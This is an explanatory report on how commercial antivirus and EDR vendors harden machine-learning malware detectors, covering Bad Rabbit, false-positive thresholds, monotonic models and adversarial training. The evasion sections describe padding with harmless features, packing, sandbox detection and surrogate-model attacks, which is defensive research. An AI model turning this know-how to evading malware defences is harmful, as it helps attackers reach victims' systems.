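# How commercial antivirus and endpoint detection vendors harden their malware detectors against evasion

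## How malware detectors work, how they are evaded, and what counts as evidence of vendor practice

Antivirus (AV) software detects and blocks malicious files and programs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on a computer, detects attacks in progress and helps to stop them. Vendors such as Microsoft and Kaspersky build machine-learning models into these products. They train the models on millions of files already known to be malicious or harmless, and the models then estimate whether a new file is malicious. Hand-written rules alone could not keep up with the number of new threats. Kaspersky said in 2025 that its automatic systems find more than 467,000 a day.

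Attackers evade a detector by changing their malware until the detector misses it, while making sure the malware still works. Hardening is any measure a vendor takes to make evasion slower or more expensive.

### One unknown file

On the morning of 24 October 2017, a computer user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) disguised as a Flash update. The computer ran Windows Defender Antivirus, and Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), by the researcher Randy Treit, retraces what the product did next. The case is nine years old, but Microsoft's current documentation describes much the same order of steps.

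Products usually begin by checking a file against the vendor's signatures and allowlist. A signature is a fixed pattern, hash or rule that identifies known malware. A hash is a short code, computed from a file's contents, that works like a fingerprint. An allowlist holds the hashes of programs the vendor knows to be harmless, such as the files that come with Windows. A match with either ends the inspection. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) places this comparison first in its reconstruction of a typical commercial design because it takes hundredths of a second. Microsoft released a specific detection for Bad Rabbit only after the outbreak had begun, so the file went on to the next step.

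That step is static detection, which judges a file from its contents without running it. The product first extracts features, the measured properties that a model takes as input, such as the file's size, the text inside it, the Windows functions it calls and the company that signed it. Kaspersky's static models take thousands of features per file and combine many decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions about feature values. Models on the customer's machine have to be small because each file the user opens has to wait for the scan to finish. Microsoft gives its local models a few milliseconds to classify a file. In St Petersburg, the local scan marked the fake update as suspicious but could not determine whether it was malware.

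Defender then did a cloud lookup, in which the product sends a description of the file to the vendor's servers, where larger models run. A model that runs there and not on the customer's machine is a cloud-side model. According to Microsoft's documentation, the description can include the file's hashes, its signer, its download address and the program that launched it. The product may keep the file from opening until the servers respond, or let it open while the analysis continues. If the description is not enough, the servers can request the file itself. In the case of Bad Rabbit, several cloud-side models flagged the description as suspicious, and the servers instructed Defender to lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network put the probability that it was malware at 81.6%. Microsoft's default setting required 90% before blocking, so Defender let the ransomware run.

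The remaining method was behavioural detection, which judges a program by what it does when it runs, either on the user's machine or in a test environment. Microsoft's servers ran their copy of the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records every change a program makes. A second neural network used the recorded behaviour and the static features to score the file at 90.7%, which was high enough for Defender to act. At 11:31, fourteen minutes after the first download, Defender blocked the file for a customer in Ukraine, the tenth to encounter it, but the first nine had already run it.

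Human analysts come last and see only a fraction of the files. Ponte and colleagues describe their job as finding new threats, variants of known malware and harmless programs that the models misjudge. Kaspersky's *Machine learning and human expertise* describes sandbox logs going to both automatic processes and human experts in parallel. Analysts work far too slowly to protect the first victim of a new file, but their findings lead to new signatures and corrected labels for the next round of training. Vendors differ in how they divide the work between people and the automatic layers.

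### Scores, thresholds and the price of a false alarm

A model gives each file a score, and the product blocks any file whose score reaches the threshold the vendor has chosen. The detection rate is the share of malware that scores at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Vendors therefore tend to choose a false-positive rate first, such as 0.1%, and set the threshold to match, which determines the detection rate. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes this practice as the norm. Bad Rabbit scored 81.6 against a threshold of 90, and what happened to nine computers depended on that difference. Treit pointed out that a customer who had chosen a more aggressive setting could have stopped it at the first computer. That setting would also have blocked more legitimate software for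 as long as it stayed on.

The arithmetic explains why vendors will not pay that price by default. Suppose that a vendor's products check 1,000,000 files a day and that 1% of them are malicious. The proportion is realistic: *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) cites a ratio of about 80 harmless files to each malicious one on a network. That leaves 990,000 harmless files. If the detector also catches 99% of the 10,000 malicious ones, the day looks like this:

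| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |

If 1% of scanned files are malicious, half of the alarms from a detector that is 99% accurate on both malicious and harmless files are false. Harmless files are so much more common that a 1% error rate on them produces as many false alarms as there are real detections.

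Vendors work at false positive rates at or below the lowest in that table. Kaspersky's white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* warns that one false positive in a million harmless files can have serious consequences for users, and it plots a test model's performance at rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) found that most academic studies that took the problem seriously reached rates between 0.1% and 1%, while commercial products had produced fewer than 20 false positives on more than a million files in a 2016 test. The academic rates are at least 50 times as high. A defence that performs well at a 1% false positive rate may lose most of its detections when a vendor adjusts the threshold to meet commercial requirements.

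Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. A few thousand harmless files are too few to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000, because the expected number of false alarms is close to zero. Ponte and colleagues tested on 19,809 harmless programs, a large set by academic standards, but even one false alarm in that set is a rate of about 5 in 100,000. *Leveraging Uncertainty* claims that every earlier study its authors knew of either incorrectly measured detection at a fixed false-positive rate or did not explain its method.

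False positives can be concentrated in a few important programs, which an average rate doesn't show. When one vendor first deployed a detector for malicious macros (small programs inside Office documents), several versions of the model flagged the same 58 harmless files as malware. Most of the files belonged to two commercial financial tools that many businesses use, and customers regarded them as mission-critical. According to *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, changing the detection threshold was no help because a threshold that cleared those 58 files would also have cleared almost everything else, including malware.

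Hand-written rules can do the same harm as models. On 30 April 2026 Microsoft released an update that made Defender flag genuine DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which signers to trust, as a trojan. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines and that some organisations rebuilt whole systems because they mistook the alerts for a real infection. Microsoft had added the detection quickly after an incident involving compromised DigiCert code-signing certificates, and the rule was too broad. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, wrote for DigiCert that its certificates remained secure and that a corrected update should restore any that Defender had deleted.

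Independent testers also penalise false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 10,000 malware samples against twenty consumer products in March and counted false alarms on a separate set of clean files. The counts ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate, 99.98%, but missed the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Microsoft stopped five fewer samples but raised 3 false alarms and received the award. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's score only if it raises more than ten false alarms, according to its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025). A vendor that accepted a few dozen more false alarms to improve resistance to evasion would lose marks for the alarms and, because the test uses ordinary malware, would get no credit for the resistance.

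### How attackers get past a detector

High thresholds make the attacker's job easier. If the threshold is 90%, an attacker whose file scores 95% only has to make it look slightly less suspicious, not harmless.

Models are vulnerable to this kind of pressure because they learn correlations. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The shortcut works on the training pictures, but anyone who discovers it can get a husky classified as a wolf by adding snow. A malware model can learn similar shortcuts. If some piece of text occurs mostly in legitimate programs, the model may give any file containing it a lower malware score. An attacker can then add that text to malware, as researchers showed against the security company Cylance's product in 2019.

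It is easier for an attacker to add material to a malicious file than to remove it. The Windows program format leaves room for data that never runs, so an attacker can pad a file with harmless material without affecting what it does. But an attacker can't delete code that the malware needs, such as the code ransomware uses to find and encrypt files. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that the success of practical evasion depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter the actual file. Changing the list of numbers that a model receives is easier than producing a working program that yields those numbers.

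Attackers have found ways to hide features that are harder to remove. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. This hides incriminating features from a static model without removing what produces them. Behaviour is harder to disguise, but some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and stays inactive until it runs elsewhere.

Criminals mostly use simple methods to evade detectors. In a July 2019 post, Microsoft described the common pattern: attackers build a new version, test it offline against antivirus products, and adjust it until none detects it before launching the campaign. Underground services sell help with this. Some groups also sign their malware with certificates obtained by posing as real companies, which is a strong sign to a detector that a file is harmless. Attackers use similarly simple methods against phishing detectors. NIST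 (2025), the US standards agency, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which 100 of 4,600 uncertain cases turned out to be deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. NIST also lists evasions of commercial security models, including Cylance's, but classes them as researchers' demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

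How well an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can calculate which change lowers the detector's score most. A black-box attacker sees only verdicts, and has to submit a file, look at the result and try again. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts, though that figure is for machine learning in general, not antivirus products. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in malware detection usually means knowing the features but not the model. Attackers without the model can also train a surrogate, their own imitation of the detector, and privately develop files that evade it. Files that fool the surrogate often fool the original. The *Arms Race* survey identifies knowledge of the feature set as critical to whether this works.

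Commercial products do not fit neatly into these categories, since an attacker may know one component completely and another not at all. Signatures and small static models are on the customer's machine, where a determined attacker can extract them, while the large models stay on the vendor's servers. Ponte and colleagues built an open imitation of a commercial pipeline and attacked it assuming the attacker had no knowledge of its internals, only the signatures, only the static model, or both. Better-informed attackers produced more effective files. White-box tests are useful even when no real attacker has full access because, as NIST argues, they show how a system performs in the worst case.

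### What the public record can prove

Vendors say little about any of this. Outsiders can only infer how commercial detectors fit together, which Ponte and colleagues attribute to "industrial secrecy." Vendors also have a security reason for secrecy, since attackers could exploit published models. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, describes a well-known vendor that announced at a conference that it published all its models and dismissed the danger because the average hacker lacked the skill to exploit them. Chistyakov and Andreev considered this reckless, and the *Arms Race* finding about feature sets supports their view. But secrecy also shields vendors from scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose it serves in a given case.

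Vendors' marketing provides some of the missing information. In a 2025 description of its endpoint products, Kaspersky claims "unprecedented precision" and reports that one internal model detects over 80% of new malicious files. The description gives no false-positive rate for that model, so readers can't tell from the 80% figure whether the detector is excellent or useless.

Claims about vendor practice therefore need sorting by how much the vendor has actually disclosed. Four grades are enough:

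1. *Deployed with published results*: the vendor names a defence that runs in its product and gives a figure for what it achieves there.
2. *Stated as deployed, without results*: the vendor lists the defence as part of the product and leaves it at that.
3. *Tested by the vendor, not reported as deployed*: the vendor's researchers describe and evaluate a defence, but do not say that customers have it.
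4. *Inferred by outsiders*: researchers work out what a product does by taking it apart, querying it or reading between the lines of public material.

The evidence for a single defence can fall into several grades. In a monotonic model, adding a feature can never lower the malware score, so an attacker gains nothing by padding a file with harmless content. Microsoft reported in a 2019 post that it first deployed such models in late 2018 and that one of them was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else had caught. This is a published result, but a limited one, because Microsoft counted the devices itself and gave no false-positive rate. Its current documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among its cloud engines, with no figures. So there is good evidence that the defence is in use now, but the only figure for how much it contributes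 is seven years old. The evidence for Kaspersky is weaker. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes and evaluates a behavioural version of the idea, and a year later Chistyakov and Andreev wrote that the company had "developed a concept" of such models for its behavioural system. That wording could equally describe a shipped feature or a research project, so the claim belongs in the third grade.

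The grades reflect how much a vendor has disclosed, not whether a claim is true. Hoffman describes researchers who reverse-engineered a deployed antivirus model and found character sequences that it strongly associated with harmless files. Their finding is graded as outside inference, but it is better evidence about that product than most claims in vendor brochures.

The kind of document matters too. Engineering posts by a vendor's own researchers give the most detail about how a defence works in practice, though the vendor chooses which incidents to write up. Some are candid about failures, and Treit's includes the nine customers whom Defender failed to protect. Product documentation is a better guide to what customers can switch on today, and it seldom contains measurements. Conference talks and papers explain the method and report tests, but the defender usually designed those tests, and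 defenders' own tests have a poor record. NIST cites a group that circumvented 13 published machine-learning defences by tailoring an attack to each, and Hoffman notes that all 13 had passed earlier tests.

A vulnerability note, which is a public notice of a flaw in a named product, can show that a bypass worked against a particular version, but not how many attackers used it or whether the fix stops variants. Independent laboratories compare many products on the same files, which no vendor document can do. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, the average product protected the computer in 99.79% of cases. The test used recent malware that was circulating widely, so the figure describes the threats most users meet and does not cover an attacker who modifies a file to evade a specific product.

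## Constraining the model so that adding harmless content cannot lower the malware score

Padding malware with harmless material works only if harmless-looking features lower the detector's malware score. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) describes the kind of rule an ordinary model can learn: a file is malware if it has features A and B and lacks feature C. An attacker who works out this rule adds C. A monotonic model cannot learn the rule because adding a feature never lowers its malware score.

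### The definition and a worked example

Suppose that a model describes each file by a list of features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). A feature may be 1 or 0 for a property that the file has or lacks, or it may be a count, such as the number of Windows functions that the program imports. The notation x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. A model f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

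An attacker who can only add features turns x into some x′ with x ≤ x′, so the constrained model's score cannot fall. If the original file scored above the threshold, every padded version does too, regardless of the amount of padding and even against a white-box attacker. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that most guarantees of this type come from image recognition and cover only small changes. An altered photograph still has to look right to a person, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so an attacker can add as many as the file format allows.

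Logistic regression is the simplest model to constrain. It gives each feature a weight and adds the weights of the features that are present to a constant called the bias. It then converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The weights below are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −4 | −3 |
| Suspicious imports | +3 | +2.5 |
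| Packed section | +2.5 | +2 |
| Valid certificate | −3 | 0 |
| Common library strings | −2 | 0 |
| Score of malware with the first two features | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Score after the attacker adds the other two | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Score of a harmless packed installer with all four | 0.03 | 0.82 |

The padded malware and the installer have identical features, so each model gives them the same score. The ordinary model allows both, while the monotonic model blocks both, which is a false alarm for the installer.

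More training cannot remove this drawback. Whenever a harmless file has every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic model must score the harmless file at least as high, so it cannot block the malware without also blocking the harmless file. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the problem on Android apps from Google Play. The share of malware affected fell as the number of features grew, from 32% with the 10,000 features that most published detectors use to 14% with 100,000 and 3% with every text string that the feature extractor produced.

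### Enforcing the constraint in trees and neural networks

For logistic regression, the training software only has to reset any negative weight to zero after each step. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that harmless features still help to set the bias during training but have no effect on the score of a new file.

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost, a widely used open-source library, can enforce monotonicity while it grows each tree. Where a tree splits on a constrained feature, the branch for higher values may not predict less than the branch for lower values. The library passes upper and lower limits down to every later split so that none of them can reverse this order. Each tree is therefore monotonic, and so is their sum.

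Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function to those sums. If no weight is negative and no activation function ever decreases, the network is monotonic. Fleshman and colleagues suggested that non-negative weights in the last layer and non-negative inputs to that layer are enough to make it monotonic, although they constrained every layer in their own experiments. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of an Android detector, a white-box attack still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer. Constraining every layer stopped the attack but cut the detector's F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 37.5 to 13.1.

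MalSets, a detector by Herzog and colleagues, needs the constraint only in its last layer. It converts each text string in an app into its own list of numbers and then keeps only the largest number in each position, an operation called max-pooling. An extra string can raise some of those maxima but cannot lower any, so the layers before the pooling can have weights of either sign. MalSets reached an F1 score of 38.4, against 48.1 for the same design with an unconstrained last layer, and no attack in the test evaded it.

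A softer alternative is to penalise negative weights during training without forbidding them. Kouzemtchenko, a Google researcher, tried this on an Android detector in the hope of recovering lost accuracy. The best penalised network missed 11.15% of malware and flagged 1.71% of harmless apps, and the attack still succeeded on 18.86% of samples. The strictly constrained network did better on all three measures, missing 6.29%, flagging 0.75% and never being evaded. In 2019 CrowdStrike presented research by one of its scientists, *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack*, which describes another training penalty that targets text appended to Windows programs.

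Kouzemtchenko's other experiment shows why a guarantee is useful. It tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces. Direct attacks on the distilled networks rarely succeeded, so distillation seemed to work almost as well as the strict constraint. But 95.3% of the files prepared against an undefended network also evaded a distilled one, because distillation had only hidden the information that the attack used to choose its changes.

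### Features that can only accumulate

The definition covers additions to the feature list, but attackers change files, so a monotonic model protects a product only if easy changes to a file never lower a feature. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built their detector around this condition in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They took 13 categories of features from an earlier research detector and asked, for each, whether an attacker could easily switch the features on, off, both or neither.

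They dropped the features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, including the metadata in a program's header and the internet addresses it contacts. They kept imports, file operations and changes to the Windows registry, because adding more of these is easy but removing one may break the malware. About half of the original 200,000 features remained.

Incer and colleagues first had to redesign several features. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packing tool, and an attacker could switch one off by changing tools, so they merged these into a single feature for the use of any packer. They also reversed the signature features to take the value 1 when a signature is missing, because an attacker can strip Microsoft's signature from a program but can hardly obtain one for malware. The model can then give signed programs a lower malware score without breaking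 monotonicity, provided attackers cannot obtain the signature. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious one, and checked the list by hand.

Gimenez and colleagues later stated the condition as a theorem. They write P ≤ P′ when the attacker's available techniques can turn program P into program P′. If the feature extractor preserves that order and the model is monotonic in the features, then no available technique can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. They also proved the converse, that any detector with this kind of robustness is equivalent to some processing of the features followed by a monotonic model. The converse has limited practical use because its proof constructs the processing step from the scores of a robust detector that one already has.

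The theorem makes it easy to tell which features can support the guarantee. Counts of sections, imported functions or suspicious keywords can, and so can total entropy, a measure of randomness summed over a whole section of the file, because adding data cannot reduce any of them. Averages and proportions cannot, because added data can lower them. For example, many research detectors use a histogram that records what share of a file each byte value makes up, and an attacker can lower the share of one value by adding others.

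Gimenez and colleagues tested what happens when a developer ignores this. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had recognised. On EMBER, a public feature set that includes histograms, an ordinary neural network withstood the attacks on 82.0% of the files, while a monotonic one withstood them on only 71.5% and was also less accurate. With 40 features chosen because they are hard to lower, the monotonic network withstood every attack. But its AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, dropped from 87.4% to 69.0%, where 50% is guessing. An unconstrained random forest, another model made of many decision trees, had an AUC of 94.6% on the same 40 features and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the files. Most of the resistance in this test came from the choice of features. The attacks were black-box and limited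 to 60 seconds each, so the forest's result may not hold against an attacker with more time.

The constraint can also fail if adding content removes a feature that raised the score, which a developer may overlook. MalConv, the neural network that Fleshman and colleagues tested, reads a file's raw bytes and fills any unused input space with a special filler value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter than harmless ones on average, so the network had learned to treat filler as a faint sign of malware. Padding a file displaced some of the filler and lowered its score, allowing 0.6% of the malicious files to evade a model that was supposed to be immune. Setting the filler's value to zero would prevent this.

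Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, which tries to learn the choice from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is safe to use. ERDALT's first layer learns combinations like this because it is trained so that no known attack lowers any of its outputs. A monotonic network then works on the combinations. With 1,033 altered files to learn from, ERDALT withstood the attacks on 96.0% of files with an AUC of 93.0%. The researchers did better on both measures with a simpler method. They discarded every feature that any known attack had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest, which withstood all the attacks with an AUC of 95.2%. Both methods learn only from attacks that the defender already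 has, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust, not certifiably robust.

### What the constraint costs in detection

Incer and colleagues ran the test closest to a vendor's situation. Their data covered 1.1 million Windows programs that users submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The ordinary model, which used all the features, detected an average of 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotonic model, which used the reduced features, detected 61.9% at 1.0%. They described the difference of about 13 percentage points as the detection given up for security.

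Other studies agree that there is a cost but not on its size:

| Study | Files and model | Measure | Ordinary | Monotonic | Malware that evaded by additions, ordinary / monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Windows, boosted trees | Detection rate at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% | not tested / none possible by design |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Windows, logistic regression on byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% / 0% |
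| Fleshman and colleagues | Windows, MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% / 0.6% |
| Kouzemtchenko | Android, neural network | False positives, with 6.29% of malware missed | 0.21% | 0.75% | 96.7% / 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues | Android, boosted trees | F1 score | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% / 0% |

The row from Herzog and colleagues shows the largest loss, 37% of the F1 score, on the hardest test. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month and measured them over the 30 months to December 2024. In Kouzemtchenko's row, false alarms more than tripled, which matters greatly to vendors even though the loss otherwise looks small. None of the five rows gives the detection rate at 1 false positive in 100,000, roughly where commercial products operate, so how much detection a vendor would lose at its own threshold remains unknown.

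The constraint lowers detection less as models age. Incer and colleagues trained a constrained and an ordinary model in March 2013, and the ordinary one detected 11 percentage points more malware among files from the same period. On files from June 2014, its lead had shrunk to about 2 points (46.6% against 44.3%), with both models' false-positive rates around 4%. A vendor that retrains often therefore gives up more detection for the constraint than one that lets its models age.

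Running both models can add this protection without lowering the detection rate. Incer and colleagues tested a rule that blocks a file if either the ordinary or the monotonic model flags it, giving the monotonic model about half of the 1% false-alarm allowance. Each model needs a stricter threshold because their false alarms add up. Averaged over the five dates, the pair detected about 75% of malware, as much as the ordinary model alone. The monotonic model by itself flagged 56%, which an attacker limited to easy additions cannot hide. Padding can still hide malware that only the ordinary model flags.

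### Microsoft's deployment and Kaspersky's experiments

Microsoft put the idea into Defender within a year of its publication. It credits Incer and colleagues in the July 2019 post that describes its first monotonic models, logistic regressions that ran on its servers. By then it had three, each for a different attack scenario. They detected less malware overall than the unconstrained baseline, as expected from the research, and Microsoft ran them alongside it. They catch malicious files that the baseline misses because of harmless features, which explains how one of these weaker models alone protected 200,000 devices a month.

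Microsoft's example was LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in early 2019. The attackers had signed it with a trusted certificate, which Microsoft's monotonic models ignore. Incer and colleagues had given credit for signatures from a short list of companies. A front company with a newly issued certificate would not be on such a list, so LockerGoga's method would fail against their design too, but signing malware with a key stolen from a listed company would work. Ignoring certificates prevents that as well, but it deprives Microsoft's monotonic models of one of the best signs that a program is harmless.

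Microsoft also presented monotonic models as key to stopping the padding attack that researchers had just used against Cylance, but it published no test against that attack. Its current documentation lists monotonic models in only one of several cloud engines, the one that analyses file descriptions sent by customers' machines. Separate engines analyse full file contents and behaviour.

Kaspersky's researchers wanted monotonicity for a different reason, to keep a detector's verdict stable while a program runs. A behavioural detector follows a log of system events that grows during the run, and it has to decide continually whether to stop the program. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* shows an ordinary model changing its verdict several times during one run. A monotonic model's score cannot fall as the log grows, so a program stays flagged once the model has flagged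 it.

The researchers made each stage of the detector monotonic. New log entries could add patterns of events but never delete one. The network used the absolute values of its weights and combined patterns by max-pooling, because the minimum and the average can both fall when a new pattern is added. The researchers trained on 2.9 million logs from Kaspersky's sandbox and tested on 1.2 million more. On complete logs, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998, while the monotonic versions reached between 0.987 and 0.994. Even the best monotonic version ranked a harmless program above a malicious one about 3,000 times as often as the ordinary model did, which is a heavy loss for a company worried about one false positive in a million.

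The real-time test reversed the result. The researchers gave each program the highest score it reached at any point, because a product that blocks programs in real time acts the first time the score crosses the threshold. The ordinary model fell to 0.51, little better than chance, while the monotonic models did as well as before. The 0.51 comes from only 1,000 logs, because rescoring with an ordinary model after every event is slow, but the drop is far too large to be due to the small sample. In one example, the monotonic model's score crossed the threshold after about 350 events, while ransomware was encrypting files, early enough to save the rest of the disk.

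It is still unclear whether customers have this model. Kaspersky says that a neural network trained on behaviour logs supplies verdicts to the detection modules on users' machines, and its *How AI helps to protect endpoints* describes a behavioural AI model that watches every process for malicious patterns. These statements establish that the product includes a behavioural model, but neither they nor the 2019 remark by Chistyakov and Andreev shows that the model is monotonic.

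### How the guarantee breaks inside a product

Products rarely act on one model's score, and combining scores can undo the guarantee. Suppose a product averages the scores of the two models in the worked example and blocks at 0.5. Both models score the unpadded malware 0.82, so the product blocks it. Padding lowers the ordinary model's score to 0.03 but leaves the monotonic model's at 0.82, so the average falls to 0.42 and the malware runs. Averaging is itself monotonic in the two scores, but the attacker can still lower the ordinary model's score. The rule that Incer and colleagues tested avoids this by letting either model block on its own.

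Microsoft feeds its monotonic scores into a stacked ensemble, a model that takes other models' scores as input. The 200,000 devices suggest that a monotonic score can sometimes determine the verdict alone. But Microsoft did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmless padding it would take to override that score. Harmless content can also override signs of malware inside a single network. When Herzog and colleagues kept max-pooling but left the last layer unconstrained, a white-box attack evaded the detector in 96.5% of cases.

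Monotonicity also does not stop someone from making a harmless file look malicious, and may make it easier, because no amount of harmless evidence can offset the planted features. Incer and colleagues set this attack aside, arguing that few people have a reason to attempt it. Chistyakov and Andreev describe a case in which someone made clean files with malware features inserted, and the files reached VirusTotal, where one scanner flagged them. The error could then spread to other vendors that relied on the shared data. Herzog and colleagues name this kind of poisoning as a weakness of their detector. A vendor can limit the damage by checking outside labels against its own records, as Kaspersky says it does.

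The most serious limit is that attackers can remove features as well as add them. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their study, and Herzog and colleagues excluded both obfuscation and the removal of malicious features, which they call an open problem. In the worked example, unpacked malware with suspicious imports scores 0.38 on the monotonic model. If packing hides those imports and adds only the packed section, the score drops to 0.27. The model is still monotonic, but monotonicity only guarantees that the score won't fall when features are added and none are removed.

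Incer and colleagues tried to address packing by treating the use of a packer as suspicious in itself. It became the second most frequently used feature in their trees, after a poor reputation score from the antivirus company Symantec. But harmless programs use packers too, and one feature cannot replace all the information that packing hides. Defender's emulation engine unpacks programs on the customer's machine and examines how they would behave. Behaviour logs such as Kaspersky's are less vulnerable to packing, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can do any damage, and the log then records what it does.

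## Training on packed, obfuscated and deliberately altered files

A monotonic model offers no protection when an attacker hides or removes the features that raised the score. Vendors try to address this by training on packed, rewritten and padded malware, which may help a model recognise newly disguised malware that it might miss if trained only on plain samples.

Vendors tend to describe this work in the same few words, usually as training on adversarial samples, but the words cover three practices:

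1. *Collecting real variants*: the vendor gathers packed and obfuscated files that criminals and software companies have made themselves.
2. *Generating variants*: the vendor runs known files through packers or automatic editing tools and adds the altered copies to the training data. This is data augmentation.
3. *Adversarial training*: the vendor searches for alterations that fool the current version of its model, trains the model on them, and then searches again against the retrained version.

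A formula makes the difference between data augmentation and adversarial training exact. Let x be a file, y its correct label and P(x) the set of altered versions of the file that still work. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how far the model's score is from the correct label, and ordinary training makes the total loss over all files as small as possible. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), instead minimise the sum over all files of

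λ · max L(f(x′), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x), y),

where the maximum runs over every x′ in P(x). The first term is the loss on the worst altered version of the file, and λ, commonly 0.5, is the weight that altered files receive. Data augmentation uses a random altered version in place of the worst one. Nobody can search all the working versions of a program, so in practice an automatic attack supplies a bad version, and the model learns to resist what that attack can find.

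### From an altered file to a retrained model

The vendor first chooses which changes to cover, which should be ones that attackers can make without breaking their malware, such as packing a program, adding content to it or rewriting its instructions. The vendor doesn't have to make this choice for collected files, because attackers have already chosen the changes in them.

Next the vendor checks that each altered file still runs. A broken file is no longer malware, and a model that trains on many of them may learn to recognise the damage. Automatic editing breaks most programs. Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* (2018) reports that only about 3% of its generated files were undamaged when run in a sandbox. Commercial packers break far fewer because they are designed to keep programs working. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues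 packed 50,724 programs with nine existing packers and one of their own, and 94.56% of the resulting files behaved like the originals. A file that runs properly can still be useless for training. When CrowdStrike tried adding unused sections and imports to programs in 2019, its open-source feature extractor could not read some of the results.

Generated files are easy to label because an altered copy keeps the label of its original. Collected files are harder to label. Many researchers count how many products on VirusTotal flag each file, but those products make mistakes about packed files. When Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, more than ten products flagged 564 of them. Labelling by these counts would have put parts of Windows into the training data as malware. A model trained on that data would repeat the error, and its verdicts could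 enter someone else's training data. Aghakhani and colleagues avoided this by relying mainly on what each program did in a security vendor's sandbox. Attackers can also plant files to corrupt training. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) found that harmless files altered to look malicious damaged a model's training more than altered malware did.

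The vendor then sets the share of altered files in the training set and retrains the model. Lucas and colleagues made altered files half of every batch, the small group of files a model learns from at one time. Augmentation needs one round of retraining because the altered files do not depend on the model, while adversarial training needs new files throughout because those that evaded an earlier version of the model may not evade the current one.

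The last step is to recheck false positives. Retraining shifts every score, so the vendor has to reset the threshold using harmless files, then compare the new model's detection rate on unaltered malware with the old model's. Some harmless files need a separate check. Trend Micro describes a malware family that modifies a Windows networking component while leaving most of it intact. Models trained on the infected copies raised more false alarms on the clean component. To fix this, Trend Micro compared each flagged file with known legitimate versions and dropped the alarm if the two were nearly identical and had the same chain of signers.

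### The packing trap

Legitimate companies also pack software, to protect their code or prevent copying. In three years of files from one security vendor's customers, Aghakhani and colleagues found that at least 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the harmless programs were packed. But if nearly all the packed files in a training set are malicious, a model can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

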